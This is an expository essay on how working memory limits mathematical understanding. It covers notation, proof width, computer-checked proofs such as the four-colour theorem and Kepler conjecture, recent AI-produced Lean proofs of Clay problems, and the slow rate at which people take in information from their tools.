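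Both groups learned their system well enough to compare numerals they had never seen, and the group with the Roman-style system did slightly better. Krajcsi and Szabó had earlier taught people two invented systems by explaining the rules, and they also found an advantage for the Roman-style one, in both adding and comparing. Neither experiment included multiplication, where place value should help most. The results do show that the easiest notation to learn may not be the best for long calculations.

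### Doing algebra by eye

Most people solve x + 5 = 8 by moving the 5 across the equals sign and changing its sign, without thinking "I may subtract the same number from both sides". For them the rule has become something they do to a symbol on the page.

If that is right, changing how an equation looks should change people's answers even when the mathematics stays the same. Landy and Goldstone (2007), in *How Abstract Is Symbolic Thought?*, tested this on 51 undergraduates. Each student saw 240 equations like this one, mixed with others to discourage shortcuts, and said whether it had to be true:

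a + b × c + d = c + d × a + b

The equation a + b × c + d = c + d × a + b is not true in general, because multiplication comes before addition. Somebody who wrongly added first would accept it, since (a + b) × (c + d) is the same as (c + d) × (a + b). The experimenters varied the spacing so that in some equations the letters to be multiplied stood close together, as in a + b×c + d, and in others the letters to be added did, as in a+b × c+d.

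The misleading spacing lowered accuracy by 38.7 percentage points compared with the helpful spacing. The instructions had reminded the students of the rule, and the students saw a tick or a cross after every answer. The equation stayed on the screen until they responded, so they did not need to remember it.

To rule out the possibility that odd spacing just makes equations harder to read, Landy and Goldstone included equations that come out the same whichever operation goes first. Spacing changed accuracy on these by only two points. They left out seven students who did badly even with neutral spacing, but the effects were still significant with everyone included.

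People usually space expressions in a way that helps the reader. Landy and Goldstone's *Formal notations are diagrams* reports that people writing expressions tend to leave less space around a multiplication than around an addition, and the most around an equals sign. The gaps have no mathematical meaning, but they group the symbols that belong together. In an experiment reported in *How space guides interpretation of a novel mathematical system*, people learned two made-up operations and had to discover which one came first. Those who saw spacing that matched the correct order were more likely to work it out, and did so sooner, than those who saw misleading or inconsistent spacing.

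Part of what feels like following a rule is grouping symbols by eye, which people do quickly and without effort, leaving more working memory for the problem. But grouping by eye can also cause mistakes. Students often turn (x + 5)² into x² + 25, which looks right because the exponent seems to apply to each term in the brackets. Someone who has stopped thinking about the rule has nothing to keep them from making this mistake.

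### Names, lemmas and the width of a proof

Notation also includes names. Once mathematicians define a word for a complicated thing, they can treat it as a single chunk. They can do the same with an argument by putting it in a lemma, a small result proved separately for use in a larger proof.

Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is a good example of how notation reduces what a reader must hold in mind at once. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. The proof starts with any finite list of primes.

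1. Multiply all the primes on the list together and add 1. Call the result N.
2. Some prime, q, divides N.
3. Dividing N by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1. So q is not on the list, and the list was incomplete.

At the last step the reader has three things in mind: the list, N and q. The second step relies on the lemma that every whole number greater than 1 is divisible by some prime. To prove it, let d be the smallest number greater than 1 that divides N. If d were not prime, a smaller number e, also greater than 1, would divide d. But e would then divide N too, which contradicts the choice of d, so d is prime.

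The reader of the lemma must keep four things in mind: N, d, e and the assumption that d is not prime. If Euclid's proof included this argument at step 2, the reader would also have to remember the list of primes. Proving the lemma separately reduces the most a reader must remember at once from five things to four, though it doesn't shorten the whole proof.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers defines the width of a proof as how much a person must have in mind at one time to follow it. He wanted a more exact way to describe what mathematicians like about some proofs than vague words such as "elegant", and he thought that memory deserved more attention. A long proof can be narrow enough to follow a piece at a time, and a short one can be too wide for most readers.

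There is no agreed unit for width. The counts above depend on what the reader already treats as one item, so the same proof may be wider for a beginner than for a professor. Learning Subwiki's *Cognitive load when learning mathematics* suggests a measure that is easier to apply, the number of steps back a reader has to go to find the justification for the current one. The two measures can differ, since a reader may need only one fact, but from thirty pages ago. Both suggest that writers should put things near where the reader will use them and name anything that comes up repeatedly.

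### An abacus in the head

Some people learn to use a notation in their heads. Children in several Asian countries learn arithmetic on an abacus, then practise until they can move imagined beads instead. On the common Japanese type, each column stands for one decimal place and has one bead worth five and four worth one. To add 68 to 47, the child adds six to the tens column and eight to the ones column, carrying where necessary, and ends with 115 on three columns. Skilled users can do this very fast.

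An abacus has far too many beads for anyone to remember separately. Frank and Barner (2012), in *Representing exact number visually using mental abacus*, studied how a group of children in India keep a picture of one in mind. The results suggested that the children split the picture into columns, so they have to remember a few columns rather than dozens of beads. Each column is a chunk, like a group of digits that a runner remembers as a race time.

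According to Discover's *A Mental Abacus Lets Math Whizzes Bypass Language*, Frank and Barner also found no clear limit on how many numbers the children could add one after another, but the children's ability fell steeply when the numbers had more than three digits. This is what one would expect if the limit is on the number of columns a child can picture. Each new number changes the picture to show the new total, and the child can forget the old one, so adding a hundred numbers requires holding no more at once than adding ten. A four-digit total needs four columns, which is about as many as most people can hold.

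Children who calculate on an imagined abacus are using a method much better than ordinary mental arithmetic, but they can't keep track of as many columns as a wooden abacus with thirteen columns provides. Similarly, a person doing algebra in their head can transform a short equation but loses track of a long one.

### Whether a good enough notation always exists

An optimist could conclude that working memory limits people only until someone finds the right notation. Al-Khwarizmi's six kinds of equation became one formula. The theory of electromagnetism that James Clerk Maxwell published in 1865 had twenty equations, most of them in groups of three, with one for each direction in space. In the 1880s Oliver Heaviside reduced these to four by using vectors, which represent all three directions with a single symbol, and by leaving out some of Maxwell's quantities. Physicists who use the notation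 of relativity write the theory as two equations.

People could not interpret graphs in which five variables interacted, but the right concept can remove the difficulty for some interactions of that size. Suppose five switches control a lamp, which is on whenever an odd number of switches are on. All five switches matter together, because knowing the positions of any four gives no clue whether the lamp is on. Yet anyone who can tell odd from even can predict the lamp by going along the row one switch at a time.

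Gowers gives a reason not to generalise from such successes. In a blog post that Learning Subwiki's *Memorization in mathematics* quotes, he says that the small capacity of short-term memory goes a long way to explain why mathematics looks as it does. He thinks it is a large part of why mathematicians find only certain statements interesting, out of all those they could make. If he is right, the history of mathematics mostly records the problems that people could fit into their heads, because they gave up on many of the others or never thought of them. The history is then good evidence that a better notation often exists, but it doesn't show whether one always does.

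No notation can greatly shorten the descriptions of most patterns. Suppose five switches control a lamp. The switches have 32 possible settings, and the lamp could be on or off for each, which makes 2<sup>32</sup>, or about 4.3 billion, possible patterns. Listing the 32 outcomes describes any pattern in 32 bits. A notation fixed beforehand has only about 4.2 million descriptions of 21 bits or less, and each can describe only one pattern. So fewer than one pattern in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the list. One of the rare exceptions is the pattern in which the lamp is on when an odd number of switches are on. With twenty switches, there are about a million settings, and nearly every pattern needs a description of about a million bits.

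One could still name one of these patterns, and the name would be a single chunk. But to use the name, a person would have to learn the million outcomes it stands for.

The things people want to understand usually have structure, unlike random patterns, and so far the laws of physics have turned out to be remarkably short. A living cell or an economy may be different, because many small facts could matter at once without any rule that sums them up. It is also hard to tell whether a particular thing has a short description. Mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can find the shortest description of every object, so a long failure to find a compact notation doesn't prove that there is none.

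Even if an idea has a short description, someone has to find it. The forum post *Draft/WIP: The Working Memory Hypothesis re: Intellectual Progress* argues that to create a new concept, a person must hold all the ideas that go into it at once, because the combination has no name yet. Whiteboards help somewhat, but some ideas may have more parts than even the best people in a field can manage. The post gives no evidence for this hypothesis. Mathematicians build concepts in stages and name each stage, which works if every stage is small enough. The Euclid proof splits easily into such stages, but no one has shown that every idea does.

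A compact notation helps only people who have spent the time to learn it, whereas paper and pencil help anyone who can write. Heaviside's four equations are short only for a reader who knows vector calculus, which students usually reach after many years of mathematics, and the two-equation version takes still more training. If a result depended on a hundred new concepts that had to be learned one after another, and each took three months to learn properly, a student would need 25 years to understand the statement of the result.

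A notation that makes one question easy can make another hard. The two-equation version of electromagnetism treats the electric and magnetic fields as parts of a single object, which is convenient for a theorist but less so for someone designing a motor. Whole numbers are a more exact example. The product of 47 and 68 is 3196 in decimal notation, or 2² × 17 × 47 as a product of primes. The prime form makes it obvious that 17 divides the number, which is hard to see from the decimal form, and multiplying two numbers in prime form only means combining their lists of primes. But adding 1 is hard in prime form. The next number, 3197, is 23 × 139, which has no primes in common with 3196.

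A number's decimal form and its prime factorization contain the same information, since each determines the other. When the number is small, a person can use whichever form suits the question and convert it when the question changes. But for a well-chosen 600-digit number, no published method can find the prime factors from the decimal form in a reasonable time, even on the fastest existing computers.

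## How computers carry out steps that no person follows

A computer performs the steps of a calculation as well as storing the results. An ordinary laptop takes a few seconds to find the prime factors of a 60-digit number. The person who typed in the number can check the answer by multiplying the factors, but sees none of the steps that produced them. This differs from a long calculation that clerks share out on paper, where a person performs every step even if no one clerk sees the whole.

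Computers are also much faster than people at long calculations. Riegler (1998), in *The end of science*, called such work "externalized deductions", which do not depend on a limited short-term memory, and he thought they would let science continue beyond the limits of human cognition. He also held that science organises experience to make predictions, rather than giving us knowledge of the universe. On that view, a computer only needs to predict correctly. Deutsch also wants explanations, so it matters for his argument what a person learns when the computer returns only the result.

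### Epistemic opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys discussed this condition in his book *Extending Ourselves* (2004) and defined it exactly in 2009. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly the parts that bear on whether to believe the result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of those elements. Multiplying 47 by 68 on paper is not opaque to the person who does it. A weather forecast that takes a billion billion operations is essentially opaque to everybody, because nobody lives long enough to follow them all.

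One objection is that this standard is too high. A programmer who knows the forecasting method and has tested the program may know everything relevant to whether to believe its forecast, without checking any of the additions. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued along these lines in 2018 that people are justified in believing the output of an opaque computation if the process that produced it is reliable, and that they can find out whether it is by comparing its results with known cases and looking at its record.

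Checking a program's past results is a good way to decide when to trust it, but it does less to help people understand a particular result. An engineer may know that a program has been right about a thousand bridges and still have no idea why it predicts that another will fail.

People can sometimes understand a computer's result without following its steps. When a computer adds up a million receipts, nobody follows the additions, but everyone understands why the total is what it is, because the explanation is in the method, which a person can learn. Unseen steps get in the way of understanding when the explanation is in the steps themselves.

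### Chess endings that people could not learn

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, used a computer to build complete tables of chess endings with only a few pieces. The program starts from positions that White has already won and works backwards, without any human advice about how to play. It marks an earlier position as won for White if White can move from it to a won position, or if it is Black's turn and every move leads to one. The program repeats this until it finds no new wins, and the finished table gives the quickest win from every position that has one.

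Textbooks treated queen against rook as a routine win. In the late 1970s Walter Browne, a several-time United States champion, took the queen against Thompson's table and failed to win within the 50 moves allowed. The table's defence included moves that strong players would hardly consider, such as leaving the rook far from its king. Browne studied the ending, tried again and won with no moves to spare, so people can learn something from a table.

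They had less success with two bishops against a knight. Experts had believed since the nineteenth century that the side with the knight could draw by setting up a particular defence. Thompson's table showed in the 1980s that the bishops nearly always win, although it can take 66 moves. John Roycroft, an authority on chess endings, studied the table at length. He divided the win into five phases but could not turn it into rules that let a person play the ending reliably. For long stretches the bishops seem to move without purpose, and the only reason anyone can give for a move is that every other move leads to a longer win, according to the table.

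A chess program can play an ending perfectly by storing the answer for every position, which takes a great deal of memory and almost no calculation. It can also work everything out from the rules each time, which takes little memory and a great deal of calculation. People can do neither, so they rely on a moderate number of remembered patterns and a little calculation. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, called this middle range the "human window".

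The ending of king and pawn against king has at most 64<sup>3</sup>, or about 260,000, arrangements of the pieces, but players learn a handful of rules instead of memorizing them all. Two bishops against a knight has up to about a billion arrangements, and nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for it, though one may exist. Michie thought that machines whose reasoning people cannot follow could be dangerous, even when correct, in places such as control rooms, where people have to judge when to take over.

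### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians faced the same problem when they began using computers in proofs. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved it in 1976.

Suppose the four colour theorem were false, and take the smallest map that needs five colours. It cannot contain a country with only three neighbours. If it did, we could merge that country into one of its neighbours, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back. Its three neighbours use at most three colours, so the fourth is free for it. Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries reducible if an argument like this shows that the smallest such map cannot contain it.

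A proof therefore needs a list of reducible arrangements such that every map must contain at least one. Every map contains a country with five neighbours or fewer, but no simple argument works when it has exactly five. Appel and Haken replaced that case with a list of nearly two thousand larger arrangements. Each sits inside a ring of up to 14 countries, and a ring of 14 has 199,291 essentially different colourings. The computer went through these colourings to show that the arrangement inside was reducible, and it took more than a thousand hours to check the whole list.

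People could check by hand the argument that every map contains something on the list. That argument ran to hundreds of pages and had some errors, which Appel and Haken repaired. People could not check the computer's part by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether a proof that no mathematician had surveyed as a whole was still a proof. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026), Haken told a congress in Helsinki that the computer could print the missing steps, perhaps on 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?"

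Haken had a point, because anyone who has followed the case of three neighbours knows what the computer was doing in the other cases. Gamburd reports general agreement that its work was tedious rather than deep. The theorem is opaque in Humphreys's sense, but people understand the strategy of its proof. They lack a short explanation of why the list works out with four colours, which many mathematicians had hoped a proof would give.

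### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no way of packing equal balls is denser than the grocer's pyramid of oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales, helped by his student Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof in 1998. The problem concerns infinitely many balls, but Hales reduced it to a question about the cluster around a single ball. A computer then solved about 100,000 optimisation problems to rule out thousands of kinds of cluster.

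Hales submitted about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. After around four years of work, a panel of twelve referees reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify the computer calculations. For the four-colour theorem, the computer had gone through a long list of similar cases, but in Hales's proof the reasoning on paper and the calculations depended on each other in many places, and the referees were exhausted before they had checked everything.

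Hales responded by starting the Flyspeck project to have a computer check the whole proof, including the parts that people had written. The project finished in 2014, after more than ten years of work by a large team. Gamburd notes that a person had still conceived the strategy and could explain it to someone else.

### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Flyspeck used proof assistants, programs that check every logical step of a proof in a formal language. A formal language has rules so exact that a program can compare one line with another without having to interpret anything. Consider a proof that the square of an even number is even:

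1. Suppose n is even.
2. By the definition of "even", n = 2k for some whole number k.
3. Substituting equals for equals, n × n = 2k × 2k.
4. By the rules for rearranging products, 2k × 2k = 2 × (2 × k × k).
5. So n × n is twice a whole number, which is the definition of "even" again.

For each line, the program looks up the rule and compares the symbols with the pattern the rule requires. If line 4 ended in 2 × (k × k), the comparison would fail and the program would reject the proof. The comparison doesn't require any understanding of what a number is, and neither does the work of Turing's clerk.

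In practice nobody writes every line. Proof assistants such as Lean, which most of the recent AI proofs use, include small programs that search for the routine steps. A mistake in one of these programs does no harm, because a separate core program, the kernel, checks whatever they find. One of the proof assistants used in Flyspeck has a kernel only a few hundred lines long, so a person can read it even if nobody can read the proof. Such a kernel is the strongest case for Durán and Formanek's view, since people can know exactly why its checks are reliable.

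The check does not show that the formal statement means what people think it means. In line 2, k has to be a whole number. If somebody mistakenly allowed k to be any fraction, 3 would count as even, because it is 2 × 1½. All five lines would still pass, but the theorem would be about every number, because every number would count as even.

Definitions in research mathematics offer many more chances for such slips. Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* is a public set of formal versions of seven famous problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. It includes tests that show why its maintainers rejected certain formulations. A reader must also check that the proof rests on no extra assumptions. Lean's keyword "sorry" lets an author leave a gap to fill in later, so a finished proof must not contain it. Because the kernel might have a bug, people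 run important proofs through several independent checkers.

To rely on a formal proof, a person has to read its statement and the definitions behind it, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

### Two hundred terabytes

In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek solved a problem whose solution leaves people much less to understand. They worked out whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, where the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third (3² + 4² = 5²).

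Such a colouring is possible up to 7,824. The team published one, and anyone can confirm it with a simple program that goes through the triples. None exists at 7,825, and proving this requires ruling out all 2<sup>7825</sup> colourings, a number with more than 2,300 digits.

The computer ruled out many colourings at once instead of trying each one. If 3 and 4 are red, for example, then 5 must be blue, which settles the colours of other numbers in turn, and a few choices often lead to a contradiction that rules out every colouring containing them. The team split the problem into about a million parts, and a supercomputer worked through them in two days on 800 processors. The record of its deductions took up almost 200 terabytes. A separate program checked the record, and other researchers later confirmed the result with a checker that they had proved correct in a proof assistant.

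People understand the question, the method and why the method is sound, but they know of no reason why the colouring fails at 7,825 rather than at some other number. There may be no reason beyond the cases themselves, as with most patterns of lamps and switches. Compared with the proof of the four-colour theorem, this one contains almost no human reasoning about the subject itself, and the mathematicians contributed a good way of searching.

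### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

AI systems also came up with the argument in the result that OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. One of the Clay Institute's seven problems is to determine whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

Four numbers circulated with the news: 10,000 agents, 88 hours, 166 pages and 616,000 lines of Lean. OpenAI's announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), gives the first two. On the order of 10,000 AI agents, language models that act in repeated steps with tools, worked at the same time in the group that found the proof, and they reached it about 88 hours after the first agents started. Turning the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest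 problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports the 166 pages, which fits the paper, OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes*, where the references begin on page 165. The line count comes from Gamburd, as neither the announcement nor the description of the code in OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* gives one.

The agents also exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, more than anyone could read in a lifetime. People chose the problem, suggested different versions of it to different groups of agents, and used another AI system to pass useful insights between the groups.

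In the theorem, a fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force acts on it. The fluid's speed grows without limit, but its energy stays finite. The Clay Institute's official problem statement allows such a force in two of its four alternatives, and the paper claims to prove both. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

A reader without training in the subject can follow the basic idea. It is easy to work out what outside force would produce any given motion of a fluid. It is hard to choose a motion whose speed grows without limit while the force stays smooth. The paper uses a vortex that gets narrower as it spins faster. When the time left before the breakdown shrinks to a hundredth, the radius of the core shrinks to a tenth and the fluid there moves slightly more than ten times as fast. The core's energy still falls to about a tenth, because the core holds much less fluid.

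By itself, this vortex would need an unlimited force around its core. The construction therefore adds rapid ripples there, and the momentum they carry cancels the part of the force that would grow without limit.

All this is in the first 23 pages, which contain a physical description and an outline of the proof. The other 140 or so pages are needed to show that the cancellation works to every order of smoothness. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told NPR that it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof. Gamburd contrasts the proof with an earlier result on a simpler set of equations by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. They had also used AI, but Buckmaster could explain their main ideas to the mathematician Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call.

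Mathematicians who spoke to NPR believe the result is correct, mainly because of the Lean check. Gamburd reports that the Clay Institute called the problem "apparently" settled. Soon after the announcement, he also wrote that nobody had publicly claimed to have read the paper in full. In November mathematicians were still trying to follow it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

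### The checked proof and the written proof

Even someone who works through the 166 pages will not have read what Lean checked, which was a separate text that an AI system wrote in Lean's language. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the two texts differ.

Bastounis and colleagues begin with an example from school algebra. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Someone tries to prove this by claiming that the expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that both factors are at least zero. The factorisation is wrong, because at x = 0 the original expression equals 1 and the factorised one equals −1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The researchers gave the bad proof to a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and asked for a version in Lean. The chatbot returned a correct proof with the right factors,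 which passed Lean's check. The check confirms that the theorem is true, but the person's proof is still wrong.

They found smaller mismatches of this kind in the Navier–Stokes proof. A lemma in the paper limits how rough the solution of an equation can be, given limits on the derivatives of the input (its rate of change, the rate of change of that, and so on). The lemma requires limits on four more derivatives of the input than it gives for the output. The closest Lean theorem requires five more, because its proof adds up a different series. The functions concerned have derivatives of every order, so five may serve the larger argument as well as four, but Lean has not checked the lemma as the paper states it. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean proof differ in both the bound and the argument for it.

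Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong, and Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI's answer is that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, nobody has certified the readable proof in the paper, because the certified Lean code, which nobody reads, proves the theorem in a different way. A mathematician who studies the paper to understand the result could spend months on a false step, even though the theorem is true.

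Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation from ordinary mathematical language into a formal one is harder, in general, than any problem a computer can solve, because no procedure can resolve every ambiguity. Their claim covers all possible texts, so people can still compare one paper with its Lean version line by line if they have the time.

### Larger proofs since September

On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof of part of another Clay problem, which asks whether Yang–Mills theory, a basis of particle physics, is mathematically sound. The written proof has 1,147 pages and the Lean version about a million lines. OpenAI asked five outside physicists to assess it, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they had checked that the formal statement matched the problem,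 which the proof assistant could not do for them. They also said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

Then on 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's language model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, he published 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. The next day independent mathematicians reported that the steps had passed several different checkers. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*, Alpöge had chosen the approach but admitted that he did not yet fully understand the proof. He warned that his summary of Claude's part "might make zero sense". Maynard put the chance that the proof is correct at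 98 or 99%.

On the same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can reach unlimited speed with no outside force, which would be a stronger result than OpenAI's theorem. Nobody outside their team had checked the claim when Hindustan Times published *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

Even the person who announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis cannot follow it. He and others may come to understand it later, because opacity in Humphreys's sense can change with time. A proof of 17 million lines may contain a short idea that somebody will extract.

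### Why AI proofs are hard to follow

Length is an obvious reason that no person follows some proofs, but an author can make a long proof easier to follow by dividing it into lemmas, as with Euclid's proof about primes. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured how well AI-written formal proofs use lemmas by comparing 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics with mathlib, the main library that people have built in Lean.

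As a simplified example, suppose a proof takes 1,000 steps when written out in full, but only 600 if every repeated piece is proved once and then cited. The available saving is 400 steps. A version that takes 876 steps achieves 31% of that saving, and one that takes 708 steps achieves 73%. Aryal's figures are 31% for OpenAI's proofs and 73% for mathlib.

Part of the gap comes from automation, which produces long stretches of steps that no author arranged. Among proofs that use no automation, the gap narrows to 55% against 86%. Aryal also found that 40% of OpenAI's proofs are larger with their intermediate claims than without them, against 13% in mathlib. These claims look like lemmas but do not make the proof smaller, and the reader has to work that out.

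Aryal also found that OpenAI's proofs are longer than mathlib's mostly because they call more automation. With automation set aside, they are no more compressible than mathlib's. Their mix of steps is very different, but that comparison does not account for differences in subject matter. Mathlib is a demanding standard, because its contributors polish proofs for others to reuse. Aryal also measured the steps that Lean checks, not how hard a person finds the argument.

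In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to produce ordinary written proofs of all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, using only Euclid's starting points and the propositions before each one. They compared these with the proofs in Thomas Heath's standard English translation. In the proofs by one model, Claude Opus 4.6, about 40% of the citations were to definitions, postulates and other starting points, compared with 13% in Heath. When the models cited earlier propositions, they tended to cite ones further back than Heath's proofs did.

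For one proposition about ratios, Heath's text argues by contradiction from three earlier results, while the AI proof builds up from the definition of equal ratios. The models unpack chunks that a human mathematician would leave packed. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established results made almost no difference.

Some of the gap arises because Heath often leaves a definition or postulate unstated, while the models had to list everything they used, so the 13% understates what his proofs rely on. The comparison also rests on one old textbook and one human version of it. Li and colleagues suggest that the models' proofs are harder to read because the reader has to keep track of more links between distant results, but they did not test this on readers.

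## How fast people can exchange information with their tools

A pocket-sized two-terabyte drive holds about 330 billion words of plain text. Reading them all at an ordinary adult speed for eight hours a day would take about 8,000 years. External memory can be as large as people like, and a computer can fill it far faster than anyone can type. But people can think about its contents only by taking them back in through their eyes or ears, which is slow.

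### Reading, listening and writing

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Adults read English silently at an average of 238 words a minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction, which has shorter words. Brysbaert estimates that they read aloud at 183 words a minute.

Some people claim to read much faster. According to *So Much to Read, So Little Time*, the speed-reading champion Anne Jones got through a new Harry Potter novel in 47 minutes in 2007, at over 4,200 words a minute, and then summarised it for the press. Good college-educated readers usually manage 200 to 400 words a minute. Brysbaert found no evidence that readers can switch to a faster way of reading, apart from scanning a text for something in particular. Jones was probably doing something closer to scanning, which can be enough to summarise a story.

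Listening has a similar limit. People understand recorded speech well at up to about 275 words a minute, and *A Lingering Question Addressed* reports that the most efficient listening speed is very close to reading speed. If people read and listen at about the same speed, the limit is probably in understanding language rather than in sight or hearing.

People write and type more slowly than they read. They copy text by hand at a little over 20 words a minute. In a study Vivek Dhakal and colleagues published in 2018, 168,000 volunteers typing online averaged about 52 words a minute.

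### Ten bits a second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) try to measure all such activities on one scale, in bits. They estimate how many different actions a person could choose between in a given time, allowing for some being more likely than others. They count only differences that matter to the task, so a typist's yawn or a harder keystroke doesn't count, because neither changes what is typed.

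An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, a figure that goes back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. The typist's rate is therefore about 10 bits a second. Meister told The Transmitter that at this rate the typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second.

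The table applies the same recipe, five characters a word and one bit a character, to the other speeds.

| Activity | Words a minute | Bits a second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying by hand | a little over 20 | 2 |
| Typing, average volunteer | 52 | 4 |
| Typing, advanced | 120 | 10 |
| Speaking to an audience, recommended speed | 160 | 13 |
| Reading aloud | 183 | 15 |
| Reading non-fiction silently | 238 | 20 |
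| Following speeded-up speech | 275 | 23 |

People are just as slow at tasks that need hardly any movement, so slow fingers do not explain these numbers. In blindfolded Rubik's cube contests, the player studies the cube before putting on the blindfold and solving it. A record-holder memorised one of roughly 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements in about 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits a second. A memory champion who learned 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in about 5 bits a second, and another who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18.

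Zheng and Meister's full list runs from about 5 to 50 bits a second, so "ten" is only a rough middle. Some of the spread comes from how researchers count. Speech was measured at 39 bits a second in a study of 17 languages, three times the figure in the table, because that study measured how predictable each syllable is from the one before, while Shannon's readers could use all the preceding text.

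Critics mostly object to what the measure leaves out. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) summarises a published comment by the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who argue that the limit holds for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight". The objection matters little for reading a proof, because that takes deliberate thought.

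A few bits can convey a great deal to a person who already knows most of the content. Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that a short sentence can carry rich content because speaker and listener share a language, a history and a situation. Xie and Alanwar cite a figure of about 42,000 words for the vocabulary of a 20-year-old American, and each word calls up things that took time to learn. A chess player who hears the name of a standard position may recall the whole plan for winning it. The slow exchange of information between people and their tools is therefore mainly a problem for new material, which long-term memory cannot supply and which usually includes the result of a long computation.

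### Looking again or remembering

Someone with a page in front of them can either remember what is on it or keep looking back. In the mid-1990s Dana Ballard, Mary Hayhoe and Jeff Pelz tracked people's eyes to see which they do. Participants copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen by dragging blocks from a supply into an empty area with a mouse.

Participants could easily have remembered several blocks, but most often they looked at the pattern before picking up a block and again before putting it down. They seemed to collect the colour on the first look and the position on the second, so they held one small fact at a time. When the experimenters moved the pattern further away, so that each look required a larger eye and head movement, people looked less often and remembered more.

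Even a short wait has the same effect. Wayne Gray and colleagues (2006) hid the pattern behind a grey box that took between zero and about three seconds to open. The longer the wait, the more blocks people placed from memory after each look. In an earlier experiment by Gray and Wai-Tat Fu, people programmed a simulated video recorder. Those who had to move the mouse and click to see the programme details often relied on their memory instead, even when it was wrong.

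People seem to use whichever is quicker at that moment, the page or their own memory, even though this sometimes makes them less accurate. A note that takes a minute to find will often go unread. But slow access can also help. Phillip Morgan and colleagues (2009) found that people who had to wait longer for information coped better after an interruption, because they had learned more of it.

### What has to come back from the page

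To subtract 94 from 3290 when both are written on paper, someone has to read the numbers back into working memory, because the paper can't do the subtraction. People also have to read written ideas back into working memory to combine them, but they often don't know that two ideas belong together.

In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, connected two groups of medical papers that hardly ever cited each other. One group reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. The other reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, tend to have unusually viscous blood. Nobody seems to have suggested in print that fish oil might help these people until Swanson read both groups of papers. A small clinical trial later found that it did help some patients.

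Both facts had been in libraries for years. But people can look something up only if they have some idea what to look for, and nobody with a question about cold fingers had a reason to search for fish. Swanson later built software that searches for such links between separate groups of papers and lists candidates, which a person then has to read.

### Amdahl's law

How much can a faster tool help if a person still has to do part of the work? Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, answered a version of this question in 1967. He was arguing that adding processors to a computer brings less than people hoped, because some parts of a program have to run one step after another. His rule applies to any work that someone shares with a tool:

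gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that the tool takes over, and s is how many times faster the tool does that work. The gain is how many times faster the whole job gets.

Suppose a calculation takes a person ten hours, nine for the arithmetic and one for setting up the problem and reading the result. If a computer does the arithmetic nine times faster, that part takes one hour and the whole job takes two, five times faster than before. If the computer is a thousand times faster than the person, the arithmetic takes about half a minute and the whole job is about 9.9 times faster. An infinitely fast computer would make the job exactly ten times faster, because the person would still need an hour to set up the problem and read the result.

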